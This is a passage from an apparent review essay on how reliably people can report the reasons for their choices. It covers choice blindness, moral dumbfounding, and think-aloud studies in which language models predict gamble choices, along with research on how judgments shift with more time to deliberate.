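Participants had a photograph in front of them, so they could have answered by describing what they liked about it. The results don't show that their reasons were equally unreliable when there was no swap. But people often have the outcome of a decision in front of them when asked to explain it.

The effect extends beyond photographs. Hall (2010) reported in *Magic at the Marketplace* that people who tasted jams or smelled teas noticed no more than a third of swaps. Even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half.

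Members of the same Swedish group then tried the trick on opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly reversed some of the moral statements people had just rated on a paper survey, so that their ratings expressed the opposite view. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said. A year later, the group published a similar study of political opinions before a Swedish election. People noticed no more than 22% of the altered answers, and as many as 48% were then willing to consider switching between the left-wing and right-wing coalitions.

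The false feedback can also affect later choices. In a 2014 study by Johansson and colleagues, people choosing between the same faces a second time were more likely to pick a face they had earlier rejected if they had been given it as their choice.

### Did they really not notice?

Some people may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, December 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 64 people. Each person made 30 choices between pictures, and the researchers swapped eight of them while measuring the person's pupils, which widen with surprise. People's pupils widened after a swap whether or not they reported it, and some people later identified swaps they had not mentioned. Grassi and colleagues concluded that people usually detect the change but hesitate to say so.

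When a person later identifies the swap, that is good evidence that they noticed it. Wider pupils are weaker evidence, because pupils can widen at an unexpected picture even if the person doesn't realise that someone has swapped it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment confirmed that people had not simply been afraid to speak up. The later changes in preference also suggest that many people took the false choice for their own. Some people probably miss the swap, and others are probably too polite or unsure to mention it.

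A person who notices the swap but defends the wrong face out of politeness still gives a reason that did not produce their choice. Their recorded reason is therefore not much more reliable than that of someone who missed the swap.

### Can a guided interview help?

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the choice blindness experiment, but for some choices an expert interviewer guided people in describing how they had chosen. In this kind of interview, the interviewer directs people back to a particular moment and away from general theories about themselves. With guidance, people detected 80% of swaps, compared with about 20% in the original protocol by Petitmengin's count. The researchers concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware through specific mental acts.

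This is a large improvement, but there are other possible explanations. People who spend longer describing a choice have more opportunity to fix the chosen face in memory, and talking at length with an interviewer may make them more willing to say that something is wrong. Detecting a swap also only requires people to remember which face they chose, so someone could detect it and still give a false reason for the choice.

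Guided recall is therefore more promising for recovering what a person thought than for establishing what caused it. Even advocates such as Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013) accept, in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, that one person's report may be flawed if a researcher takes it at face value as a complete and objective description of that person's thinking.

### People can often say what mattered to them

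Hardly anyone would suspect that an item's position on a table influences their choice. In ordinary choices, however, such as finding a home to rent, people can usually see the considerations that matter. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested how well people know their own priorities in such choices. In the main studies, each person made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. Afterwards, people rated how much each attribute had influenced them. The researchers fitted models to each person's choices to estimate the attributes' actual weights, then correlated these with the person's ratings.

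They also gave other people a record of someone's choices, asked them to infer that person's weights, and paid them for accuracy. This is close to the standard Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. The average correlations with the fitted weights were:

| Choices | Everyone | People who used more than one attribute | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same set of choices for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | about 0.63 |
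| Homes, different choices for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | not tested |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | about 0.32 |

The people who made the choices clearly did better than the observers, even though nobody paid them to be accurate. They also did better than a sample of 147 decision scientists expected. The scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the homes, and only three predicted 0.80. People were worse at saying how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified the method that best fitted their choices, whereas about 17% would have done so by guessing.

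These results are strong evidence against the idea that people have no special knowledge of their reasons. They don't prove that this knowledge comes from introspection, because people also know things about their own past and tastes that an observer doesn't. For prediction, though, the accuracy of the knowledge matters more than where it comes from.

The task also made accurate reporting unusually easy. The attributes were in a table, and the researchers had told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. In the studies of homes, about half of the participants relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, had warned that making people choose 100 times may push them into simpler strategies than they normally use, and their own method needs only 14 choices. They also found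 what they called suggestive evidence that people who better knew how much weight they gave each attribute were more satisfied with their choices.

In Morris's studies, people's accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than others, so a listener can't identify the reliable reporters by asking people how well they know themselves.

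Two other tests gave weaker results. *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making* (Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2025) tested 727 people on 11 well-known biases, including the pull of an irrelevant starting number. People's estimates of how much each bias had influenced them correlated with its actual influence at 0.3 to 0.45. So people are somewhat aware even of influences like these, but considerably less than they are of their priorities in choosing a home.

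Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choices, compared the attribute that each of 471 people ranked as most important with the one that best explained that person's choices. The two matched for only 12.9% of people, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing among nine attributes. But each person made just 27 choices, and the simulations by Morris and colleagues suggested that about 100 were needed to measure accurately how much weight a person gives to nine attributes. Some mismatches could therefore be errors in estimating what influenced people rather than errors in what they reported.

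### Having no reason, or having one the interviewer rejects

Moral judgments seem to be a harder case than judgments about homes, because people often hold them strongly without any list of attributes. In an unpublished study in 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told students about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Students who called this wrong often mentioned birth defects or emotional harm. When the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out, many dropped their reasons but kept their verdict, saying they couldn't explain it but knew it was wrong. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding, and Haidt used it to argue that moral judgments usually come from intuition, with reasons added afterwards.

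Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman replied in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015) that the students had reasons, but the interviewer had refused to accept them. Many people don't believe that such an act would be harmless, even when a story describes it that way. Others think incest is wrong whether or not it causes harm. When Royzman and colleagues excluded everyone who held either view, almost nobody remained who condemned the act without a reason.

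Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalizations*, objected that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire does not show that it produced the judgment. They also checked whether people mentioned the reason unprompted and applied it consistently to other cases. When the reason was about harm, few people passed all the tests, and the researchers again found dumbfounding.

Royzman's criticism shows that the original interviews could not distinguish people who had no reason from people who had one and gave up defending it. McHugh's criticism is also fair, but people apply many of their real principles inconsistently, so applying a reason inconsistently doesn't prove that it was invented. Researchers have not settled how common dumbfounding is. In the meantime, someone collecting moral reasoning should allow "I just think it's wrong" as an answer. It may be the most accurate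 answer the person can give, and an interviewer who keeps pressing will probably get one that sounds better but may be less accurate.

### Which reports deserve trust?

If someone who doubts a jobs figure mutters that it leaves out part-time work, they very probably had that thought, but the same remark an hour later is closer to a well-informed guess. In either case, the thought may not have caused the doubt. The best way to find out is to change the supposed reason, for example by showing the person a figure that includes part-time work, and see whether the doubt goes away.

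Without such a test, the content of a reason is a useful guide to whether it moved the person. People are most likely to be right about their reasons when they weighed a few considerations that they could clearly see, as with the homes. Experts who have learned explicit rules for a judgment can also report them fairly well, although Nisbett and Wilson noted that they may simply be reciting the rules. People are more likely to miss influences that seem too trivial to matter, such as the order in which they read two articles. Nisbett and Wilson also expected them to overlook tone of voice and things that did not happen. For example, someone may distrust a politician because the politician never answered a question, but explain the distrust by something the politician said.

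The wording of the question also affects whether people give reasons that did not move them. They can answer "What went through your mind when you saw the figure?" by recalling their thoughts, but "Why did you doubt it?" requires them to name a cause, and "Did the politician's manner put you off?" suggests a cause to them.

### When an invented reason becomes a premise

Suppose someone explains their doubt about the jobs figure by wrongly saying that it leaves out part-time work. With more time to think, they may give up that reason, because they can look up what the figure includes. Questions of value usually can't be checked this way, so people may go on to build on a reason they made up.

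Suppose someone feels uneasy about letting people sell a kidney because they sense that bodies should not be for sale, but they have never put this into words. When an interviewer asks why they object, they give a familiar, respectable reason, that buyers would exploit the poor. They spend the next three hours thinking about exploitation, read about minimum prices and independent advisers, decide that these would protect sellers, and conclude that sales should be legal. Every step may be sensible, but none addresses what bothered them. If the interviewer hadn't asked, they might have spent that time on a different question and reached the opposite conclusion.

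There is evidence that giving reasons can strengthen a mistaken view of one's own opinions. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, secretly reversed some of people's answers to political questions. People corrected only about half of the reversals. Their opinions shifted towards the false answers, and the shift remained a week later. It was considerably larger among people whom the researchers had also asked for arguments. The study differs slightly from the kidney case because the researchers planted a false opinion rather than a false reason, but it shows that arguments people make up on the spot can influence what they think later.

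People may not notice that their view has changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman on busing, the policy of transporting pupils to other schools to achieve racial integration. High school students discussed busing with another student whom the researchers had prepared to argue against the group's view. Most of the students who had supported busing came out against it. On average, they then recalled having originally opposed it, even though the researchers had said they would check the students' answers. So if a person's view changes between the third minute and the third hour of reasoning, their account of the change may be wrong, and only a record from the third minute would show their earlier view.

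The kidney seller's critic may not have made a mistake. People often discover what they value by trying out reasons, and someone who accepts an argument after careful thought may have good grounds for calling it their own. But then their slow judgment depends partly on what someone asked them along the way, so there is no fixed judgment for a system to predict. A team that collects early reasons to predict later judgments could check for this by asking only half of its participants for reasons at the start. If the two halves reach different conclusions after three hours, asking for reasons has helped produce the judgments the team wanted to predict.

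## Do recorded thoughts predict choices better than past choices do?

A stated reason can help predict a choice even if it didn't cause it. A shopper who praises the right-most stockings will probably choose them, whatever drew the shopper to them. Verbal reports might therefore be useful for prediction even though people leave things out or make them up. The usual alternative is to predict from past choices alone, on the economists' principle that what people say is weaker evidence than what they do. Several recent studies have compared the two kinds of data, nearly all using choices between gambles.

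### One choice, several procedures

Past choices have their own weakness, because people can arrive at the same choice in different ways. In a made-up example, three people choose between £30 for sure and a coin toss that pays £50 for heads and nothing for tails, and all three take the £30. The first works out that the toss pays £25 on average (its expected value), which is less than £30. The second compares only the worst result of each option, £30 and £0. The third always takes a certain sum when one is offered.

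If the prize for heads rises to £80, the toss pays £40 on average, so the first person switches and the other two don't. To separate the second from the third, one could offer a pair in which neither option is certain, such as a toss for £20 or £40 against a toss for £0 or £80. The second person would take the toss that pays at least £20, while the third would have no rule to apply. Each additional procedure requires more pairs, and nobody knows in advance how many procedures there are. In psychologists' terms, choices underdetermine the process behind them.

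Collecting more choices helps only if the person sticks to one procedure. Someone might work out averages when the arithmetic is easy and go by the worst possible result when it is hard. A model fitted to all their choices could then describe a procedure they never used. Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, argue that research on risky choice has relied far too heavily on the assumption that people don't change procedure. A remark such as "half of fifty is only twenty-five" could show from a single choice that the person was averaging, provided that it reflects what they were doing.

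### Words spoken just before the choice

Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2025), in *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, used one of the largest think-aloud collections, with 44,038 choices between gambles and a transcript for each. Language models that read the transcripts predicted the choices better than classic theories and neural networks did. The method carried over from one person to another with only a few examples. The transcripts also guided language models to reason more like people.

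Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2024) had described the method in a conference paper, *Evaluating Predictive Performance and Learning Efficiency of Large Language Models*. In the first experiment, 72 students each made 19 choices taken from the article in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory. Under that theory, people feel losses more strongly than equal gains and give small probabilities too much weight. In the second experiment, 468 people each made between 60 and 100 choices. Participants spoke their thoughts aloud and then pressed a button to choose an option.

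The researchers gave each transcript and the two gambles to a language model and asked which gamble the person had chosen. The models had no training on the task. In the first experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4 was right 83.0% of the time with the transcript and 51.1% without it, which is about chance. Nearly all the language models beat prospect theory and the neural networks, although the researchers had fitted those to the participants' other choices.

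In the second experiment, the team also trained an open model, LLaMA 2. With 5% of the training set, it reached 69.4% accuracy, which prospect theory needed about 85% of the set to match. So transcripts can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. But 69.4% is not very high for a model given what the person said about the choice in question, and a newer model might well do better.

The comparison with past choices is uneven, because the transcript concerns the choice that the model has to predict, while the past choices concern other gambles. Some participants presumably said something like "I'll take the safe one" before pressing the button, which would help predict their choice without showing how they made it. Xie and colleagues do not report removing such announcements in the 2024 experiments. They could test how much the announcements contributed by cutting each transcript just before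 the speaker first favours an option and measuring how far the accuracy falls.

The same doubt applies to the result about transfer between people. Xie, Xiong and Wilson attribute it to shared patterns of thought, and they may be right, but shared vocabulary could also explain it. Almost anyone who dwells on the word "guaranteed" is leaning towards the guaranteed sum, and a model could learn that from a handful of examples without learning anything about how people weigh risks. In an earlier project, *Text2Decision*, the same researchers tried to infer people's leanings from think-aloud text using a model trained only on descriptions of gambles.

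### Reasons written after the choice

Fuławka and colleagues had 86 adults in a Berlin laboratory choose one gamble from each of 20 pairs, 16 of which came from Kahneman and Tversky's article. Participants knew that one of their choices would be played out for real money. After each choice, they typed an account of how and why they had made it, listing the steps in order if they could. Half of the accounts were 27 words or fewer.

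To code these accounts, the researchers drew up 47 possible reasons, some from theories of choice and some from simple features of the gambles, such as the largest prize. They wrote each reason both as a sentence and as a formula for calculating which gamble it favours. For example, one reason favours the gamble whose most likely result is better. They then tested how well eight language models applied the sentences to the gambles. The best was Qwen3-235B, an open model whose answers matched those of the formulas more than 96% of the time.

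Qwen then read all 1,720 accounts and, for each reason separately, rated its confidence from 0 to 100 that the person had used it. The researchers counted a reason as present if it scored at least 80, and a typical account had seven such reasons. Each one counted as a vote for the gamble its formula favoured. In 95% of cases, the person had chosen the gamble with the most votes, counting ties as half right.

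The researchers picked the cut-off of 80 partly because it gave a good match, but this can't have made much difference, since every cut-off from 20 to 80 gave a match of 95% or 96%. The ratings also differed according to which gamble a reason favoured. Only 2.4% of reasons favouring the rejected gamble scored above 50, compared with 37% of those favouring the chosen one.

It is unclear how many of the reasons came before the choice. Someone who took the £30 on a whim could write afterwards that it was certain and that they couldn't lose. Both statements are true and favour the £30, so the coder would find a perfect match. People in the choice blindness experiments gave reasons afterwards even for faces they had not chosen. If every participant in Berlin had chosen on a whim and then looked for something good to say about the choice, the match could still have been close to 95%.

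The match therefore shows that the model could tell which gamble the writer was defending, but not whether the reasons influenced the choice. The researchers told the model to ignore any stated choice, but this doesn't solve the problem, because praising certainty identifies the certain option as clearly as naming it. Fuławka and colleagues acknowledge that people's explanations after a choice may differ from their thinking during it. Their set-up might allow a partial check, because the screen hid the amounts and probabilities until people uncovered them, as Mouselab does. Anyone who claimed to have compared the probabilities without ever uncovering them must have been mistaken.

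### Using old words to predict new choices

A stricter test uses what people said about some choices to predict others, without giving the model what they said about the choices it predicts. Fuławka and colleagues repeatedly set aside four of each person's 20 choices, counted how often each reason came up in the other 16, and gave common reasons more votes than rare ones. The table shows the share of set-aside choices that different versions of the model predicted correctly.

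| Basis of the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Everyone's reasons on all the problems | 65.1% |
| The same person's reasons on other problems | 65.1% |
| Other people's reasons on the same problem | 76.3% |
| The same, using only people with similar reasons | 76.8% |
| Prospect theory, fitted to these participants | 73.1% |
| Prospect theory, with values published in 1992 | 74.8% |

Other versions used choices alone and counted every reason consistent with what someone had chosen, whether or not the person had mentioned it. Using recorded thoughts instead improved accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when the prediction relied on the same person's other choices. Predictions that relied on other people facing the same problem were much more accurate, and using recorded thoughts gave them no advantage over using choices alone.

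That is not surprising, because a prediction based on the problem is the same for everyone who faces it. The most accurate such prediction is always the more popular gamble, which a researcher can find by counting choices. The narrow win over prospect theory is also less impressive because predictions from the reason counts could use 20 separate tallies, one for each problem, while prospect theory's predictions all come from the same few quantities.

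Recorded thoughts did narrow the possible explanations. Measured by the effective number of reasons sharing the votes, predictions from past choices drew on about 40 of the 47 reasons, while predictions from recorded thoughts drew on about 25. This reduces underdetermination, as one would hope. But the discarded reasons may include some that influenced people and were hard to put into words.

The middle rows of the table follow from the study's main finding, that reasons depended far more on the problem than on the person. When one option was certain, most people mentioned certainty or avoiding a loss. When both were risky with similar odds, they talked about the amounts. In a statistical model of the ratings, differences between problems accounted for about eleven times as much variation in reasons as differences between people did.

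If this holds more widely, recordings of other people thinking about the politician's jobs figure may predict someone's view of it better than recordings of that same person thinking about something else. But Kahneman and Tversky designed their problems to pull people in different directions, which makes the differences between problems large. The participants were also fairly alike, with an average age of 28, and had no stake in the questions beyond a few euros. People probably differ more over a politician than over a lottery. In *New TUD study* (TU Dresden, 2026), Fuławka suggests that explanations may be especially valuable for complex decisions, such as those about medical treatment or public policy. That is plausible, since such decisions give people more ways to simplify, but a study of 20 gambles can't confirm it.

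### Letting a program search for the procedure

Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, also used what people said about some choices to predict other choices, but without first fixing a list of reasons. They used think-aloud records from 72 people, who each made 19 of Kahneman and Tversky's choices. For each person, a language model wrote short programs that take in two gambles and output a choice, then tried to improve on the best program so far. The model saw only the person's choices in one condition and also saw the transcripts in the other.

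The researchers scored the programs on ten choices withheld from the language model's instructions. The score, BIC, rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. The programs based on transcripts scored better for 43 of the 72 people (59.7%). If transcripts made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight. The evidence for an average improvement was much stronger (p = 0.001), so the transcripts must have helped some people's programs a good deal more than they harmed others'.

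This is some of the better evidence that recorded thoughts contain predictive information that past choices don't, because the finished programs had to predict the ten choices without reading what the person said about them. The test isn't quite clean, since the search also used those ten choices to pick the best program. This was true in both conditions, so it doesn't obviously favour the transcripts, but testing the programs on choices the search hadn't used would settle whether it does.

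The transcripts also changed the kind of program the search found. The researchers sorted the programs into three main families. One family combines each gamble's amounts and probabilities into a single value before comparing the gambles. Another mainly compares the gambles directly, for example by subtracting one value from the other. The third applies rules, such as doing one thing if a loss is possible and another if it is not. For 69.4% of people, the best program with transcripts belonged to a different family from the best one without them. The most common change was from direct comparison to combined values.

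Xie and colleagues conclude that think-aloud data can reveal mechanisms that choices alone cannot. Judging this requires knowing how often the family changes when the search runs twice on choices alone, which they don't report. A search based on at most nine choices could easily end in a different family each time. If two searches without transcripts disagreed for 60% of people, the 69.4% would be very weak evidence for their conclusion.

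Even a reliable change of family would not prove that the new program works the way the person does. A program that values both gambles and picks the higher value will always make the same choice as one that subtracts one value from the other and checks whether the result is positive or negative. No number of choices can distinguish the two programs, so any reason to prefer one has to come from the person's recorded words. Those words may be reliable evidence of how the person decides, but better predictions of choices don't show that they are.

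### Checking against a known procedure

Researchers can avoid this problem by telling people which procedure to use, as *Decoding Latent Decision Strategies from Think-Aloud Protocols* did for choices over time, such as £20 today or £30 in a month. A person can judge each option as a whole, asking how good £20 today would be, then £30 in a month. Or they can compare one feature at a time, asking whether an extra £10 is worth a month's wait.

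In the first experiment in *Decoding Latent Decision Strategies from Think-Aloud Protocols*, people chose freely while thinking aloud. In the second, they followed instructions about strategy. Three language models rated each transcript for signs of the two strategies. The ratings reflected the shifts that the instructions produced. When people chose freely, differences in the ratings also corresponded to which mathematical model best fitted their choices.

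This is a valuable check because the researchers knew what people were supposed to be doing and didn't have to infer it from the choices. Its weak point is that an instruction to compare features may change how people talk more than how they decide, since anyone who has just heard about amounts and delays will tend to mention them. It would help to also track how people search through the information. *Search predicts and changes patience in intertemporal choice* (Reeck et al., 2017) found that randomly assigning people to different ways of searching changed how patient their choices were. An experiment that instructed people, recorded their speech and tracked their search could show whether speech and search both change with the instruction.

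### Reasons that no participant gave

A language model can also produce reasons itself. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried this without human transcripts in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*. They gave a small language model pairs of gambles and had it write out its reasoning, then predict what percentage of people would choose each gamble. The model made 12 attempts at each problem. An attempt scored higher the closer its prediction was to the true percentage, and training made the model more likely to write reasoning like that in its higher-scoring attempts. They trained it on 13,102 problems and then tested it on 1,462 new ones.

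The model's predictions on the new problems were typically off by about 12 percentage points. Two versions of the same model that had learned to give percentages without reasoning were equally accurate. So the reasoning did not make the predictions more accurate, and its value depends on whether it explains the predictions.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the predictions depended on the written reasoning by swapping it between the trained and untrained models. The untrained model's typical error fell from about 26 points to about 15 when it read the trained model's reasoning instead of its own. The trained model's error rose from 12 to 26 when it had to use the untrained model's reasoning. The reasoning clearly affected the predictions, but part of the effect may be copying, because the team removed only the final formatted answer and the remaining text sometimes included an estimate.

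The most revealing tests used artificial choices generated by a known rule. When the rule was always to take the gamble with the higher expected value, the model's reasoning came to consist mostly of expected values, but it still sometimes included dislike of risk, which had played no part in the choices. In another test, the artificial choosers tended to prefer whichever gamble had fewer possible results. The model learned to predict these choices almost perfectly, scoring about 0.97 out of 1. Yet dislike of complexity, the one consideration that mattered, rose only from about 16th to about 6th most common in its reasoning.

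Zhu and colleagues suggest that the error arose because the model's instructions still described the task as one about human psychology. That may well be the cause, but the result still shows that a model can predict choices very well while giving mostly wrong reasons for them. Nobody could have caught this error with real human choices, because nobody knows the rule behind them. When trained on human choices, the model cited expected value more than anything else, while Fuławka's participants seldom mentioned it. The two studies used different gambles, and expected value may be awkward to put into words, but the difference is still a good reason not to treat the model's reasoning as a record of what people thought.

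### Does good prediction amount to explanation?

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that researchers often conflate predicting what people choose, producing a believable reason for the choice, and identifying what led to it. Someone could achieve the first two by combining a good predictor with a separate system that writes believable reasons without knowing how the predictor works. In a comparison by Zhu's team, 20 students and academics judged the trained model's reasoning more reasonable than the untrained model's 61.5% of the time. This is evidence that the trained model produces believable reasons, but a system that knew nothing about how the predictions were made might have scored just as well.

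Wang says that to claim the third, researchers should first state exactly what they are explaining. They then need evidence that suits the claim and that a mere storyteller would fail to produce, and they should apply the conclusion only to the people and tasks they tested. Wang uses Zhu's study as an example. Suppose the claim is that people chose as they did because they strongly dislike losses. The researchers could describe the same payoffs as gains in one version and losses in another, or find pairs of gambles where a dislike of losses favours one option and a general dislike of risk favours the other. If the explanation is right, it should predict how the choices change.

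The best objection to this standard is that it would also rule out much of what people say about themselves. Psychologists learn from those accounts despite their faults, and Morris and colleagues found that people can report accurately on how they choose between homes. A language model that only sorts such reports passes on whatever self-knowledge they contain. Wang answers that psychologists accept verbal reports only with safeguards, and that language models should meet the same conditions.

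The reply works for some of these studies but not others. Fuławka's reasons came from the people who made the choices, so they deserve about as much trust as any written explanation collected immediately after a choice. Zhu's reasons came from a model that had never read a participant's account. They are connected to the participants' thinking only in that they helped predict the results, so they are open to the error that the artificial choices exposed.

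Someone who only wants to predict choices may not need to know which procedure a person uses, as long as conditions stay the same. While the coin toss pays £50, mistaking the person who works out averages for the one who fears the worst result still gives the right prediction, because both take the £30. When the prize rises to £80, the same mistake gives a wrong prediction. Extra time to think also changes the conditions, and may affect the two people differently. The first has already worked out the average, while the second might still do so and change their mind.

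### Where the recordings stop

None of these studies gave people the same choice again an hour later, with a calculator and a friend to argue with. Xie's participants spoke and then pressed a button, and Fuławka's wrote down their reasons and went on to the next pair of gambles. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well words predict the choice at the end of the recorded thinking. A record could predict that choice perfectly and still be useless for predicting a later one.

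The remarks that best predict a person's next choice may differ from those that best predict what they would choose with more time. "I'll take the thirty" is very useful for predicting the next button press, but it doesn't indicate whether the decision will last. "I should really work this out, but never mind" is a poor clue to the button press, yet it might be the most informative remark in the transcript for predicting what the person would choose after another hour.

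## How do judgments change when people get more time?

To find out whether a remark predicts what someone would conclude after another hour, researchers have to give people that extra hour. But "more time" can mean thinking alone or talking to others, relying on existing knowledge or looking things up, and doing so in one sitting or over several weeks.

Suppose the politician claims that the country gained 200,000 jobs last year, and someone decides after three minutes that this is probably false. If they think about it alone for three hours without looking anything up, they may remember two earlier exaggerations and become more certain. If they spend the three hours online, they may find an official figure of 204,000 and decide the claim is true. If they talk to friends, they may learn that most of the new jobs are part-time and decide the claim is too misleading to count as true. If they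 come back to it a month later, the statistics office may have revised the figure to 150,000, and they would call the claim false again.

The person reasons sensibly each time, so none of these conclusions is the only answer to what they would think with more time. A prediction has to specify the conditions, such as three hours alone with a search engine. Evans's group defined slow judgment broadly enough to include both research and discussion, so anyone using their definition still has to choose the conditions.

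### Asking the same question twice

Psychologists have mostly studied a much narrower case, in which one person answers the same question twice and learns nothing new in between. In this two-response method, people first give whatever answer comes to mind, and then can take as long as they like over a final answer.

Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, used the method to test a popular theory that people start with an intuitive answer and sometimes correct it by thinking more slowly. Some of their problems gave the sizes of two groups, such as 995 I.T. technicians and five boxers at an event, and described someone picked at random as strong. Many people guess a boxer. The standard answer is a technician, because there are 199 technicians for every boxer, and "strong" would have to fit boxers about 199 times as often to make the two equally likely. The other problems were syllogisms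 with a believable conclusion that doesn't follow, such as "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers."

Across four experiments, 419 people took part. To keep the first answer intuitive, two of the experiments allowed only three seconds for it, about as long as people needed to read the problem and click. Two made people remember a pattern of dots while they answered, and one of these also had the time limit. The results were similar in all four:

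| First answer, then final answer | Group-size problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

People changed their answer on about 13% of the group-size problems and 10% of the syllogisms. When their final answer was right, their first answer had usually been right too (75% of the time for group-size problems and 88% for syllogisms), which is hard to reconcile with the theory. About a quarter of the changes on group-size problems, and more than a third of those on syllogisms, were from right to wrong.

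These figures probably understate how much people's answers would change if they thought for longer. Participants could take more time but didn't have to, and they earned at most 50 cents. Earlier researchers who used the method had noticed that people spent little time on their second answer. In one of the four experiments, people also had to keep the dots in mind until they gave their final answer.

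Comparing separate groups of people suggests a somewhat larger effect. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which limiting people's ability to deliberate lowered their accuracy on a range of reasoning problems from 62% to 52%.

### Moral dilemmas

In the best-known moral dilemmas, people judge whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five. De Neys reports that in two-response studies, people who accept the sacrifice in their final answer have typically accepted it in their first answer too, and that corrections are rare. These results don't support an influential theory that people quickly reject the sacrifice and need to think longer to accept it. Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys found the same pattern of first and final answers when people chose between keeping money and sharing it.

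Experiments that compare separate groups also find little effect. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Some limited people's time or distracted them, and others made them wait or told them to think carefully. On average, more deliberation increased acceptance of the sacrifice by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. That would be a shift of two or three percentage points on a dilemma that divides people evenly. Small studies that contradicted the theory seemed to be missing from the published literature, and one correction for this reduced the estimate to slightly below zero.

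In one large experiment, *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, people accepted the sacrifice in 48.6% of dilemmas under time pressure and 45.3% after a delay. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts.

Group averages like these can't show how many individuals would change their minds, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The two-response studies are more useful here because they compare each person's first answer with their second.

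Time seems to matter more for some other moral decisions. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, people playing a cooperation game under time pressure were less likely to use punishment to promote cooperation and more likely to punish antisocially, for instance by penalising a partner who had cooperated.

### What people do when time is short

In 1988, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson used Mouselab, the program that hides information in boxes, to study how people adapt to a time limit. Participants chose among gambles with no time limit, 25 seconds or 15 seconds. With 25 seconds, people mostly opened boxes faster, and they also became somewhat more selective about which ones to open. With 15 seconds, many also switched from evaluating one gamble at a time to comparing what all the gambles would pay for a single outcome, such as the most likely one.

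Using a simpler strategy when time is short can be sensible. When Payne and colleagues simulated different strategies on a computer, a thorough one did badly if time ran out halfway through, and a cruder one that could finish in time often did better.

The stage at which a recording was made therefore affects what it can predict. In a made-up example, someone is choosing one of three flats. With two minutes, they weigh each flat's rent, size and location, and pick the second cheapest because it is close to work. With one minute, they do the same thing faster. With ten seconds, they compare only the rents and take the cheapest. The one-minute recording would be a good basis for predicting the two-minute choice, but the ten-second recording would be a poor one because it contains nothing about how much the person cares about location.

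A team collecting short records could test whether a time limit changes how people reason by giving the same people several limits. If people only speed up as the limit gets tighter, their short records are probably a shortened version of how they would think with more time. If they search in a different order, the limit is too tight.

### A forced delay

Delay had a much larger effect in a 2023 experiment by Brian Flanagan and colleagues, which *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) describes and reanalyses. People judged whether someone had broken a rule. For example, a rule might ban shoes in a flat to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes violates the text of the rule but not its purpose, while a barefoot visitor with filthy feet does the reverse.

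Some participants had to answer within 4 seconds, and others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. The table shows roughly how many percentage points each kind of violation added to the share of people who said the rule had been broken.

| | Within 4 seconds | After 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Violating the text | 48 | 66 |
| Violating the purpose | 39 | 24 |

Under time pressure, people gave the text and the purpose fairly similar weight, but after a delay the text mattered much more. It follows from these figures that people in a hurry were about 9 points more likely to condemn cases like the new shoes than cases like the dirty feet, compared with about 42 points after the delay.

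A model trained only on the quick answers would therefore be systematically wrong about the delayed ones. It could do much better by learning the shift towards the text, because that pattern holds across people. Similar shifts may exist elsewhere. In *Additional deliberation reduces pessimism* (Gawryluk and Krawczyk, 2025), people valued lotteries quickly and could then revise their valuations. The study found that the extra deliberation made them less pessimistic.

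However, the people who had to wait in Flanagan's experiment also had to justify their answers in a short paragraph, so time was not the only difference. Part of the shift towards the text could come from having to give reasons, because it is easier to write "the rule says no shoes" than to explain what the rule is for and why new shoes don't matter.

### Jams, courses and posters

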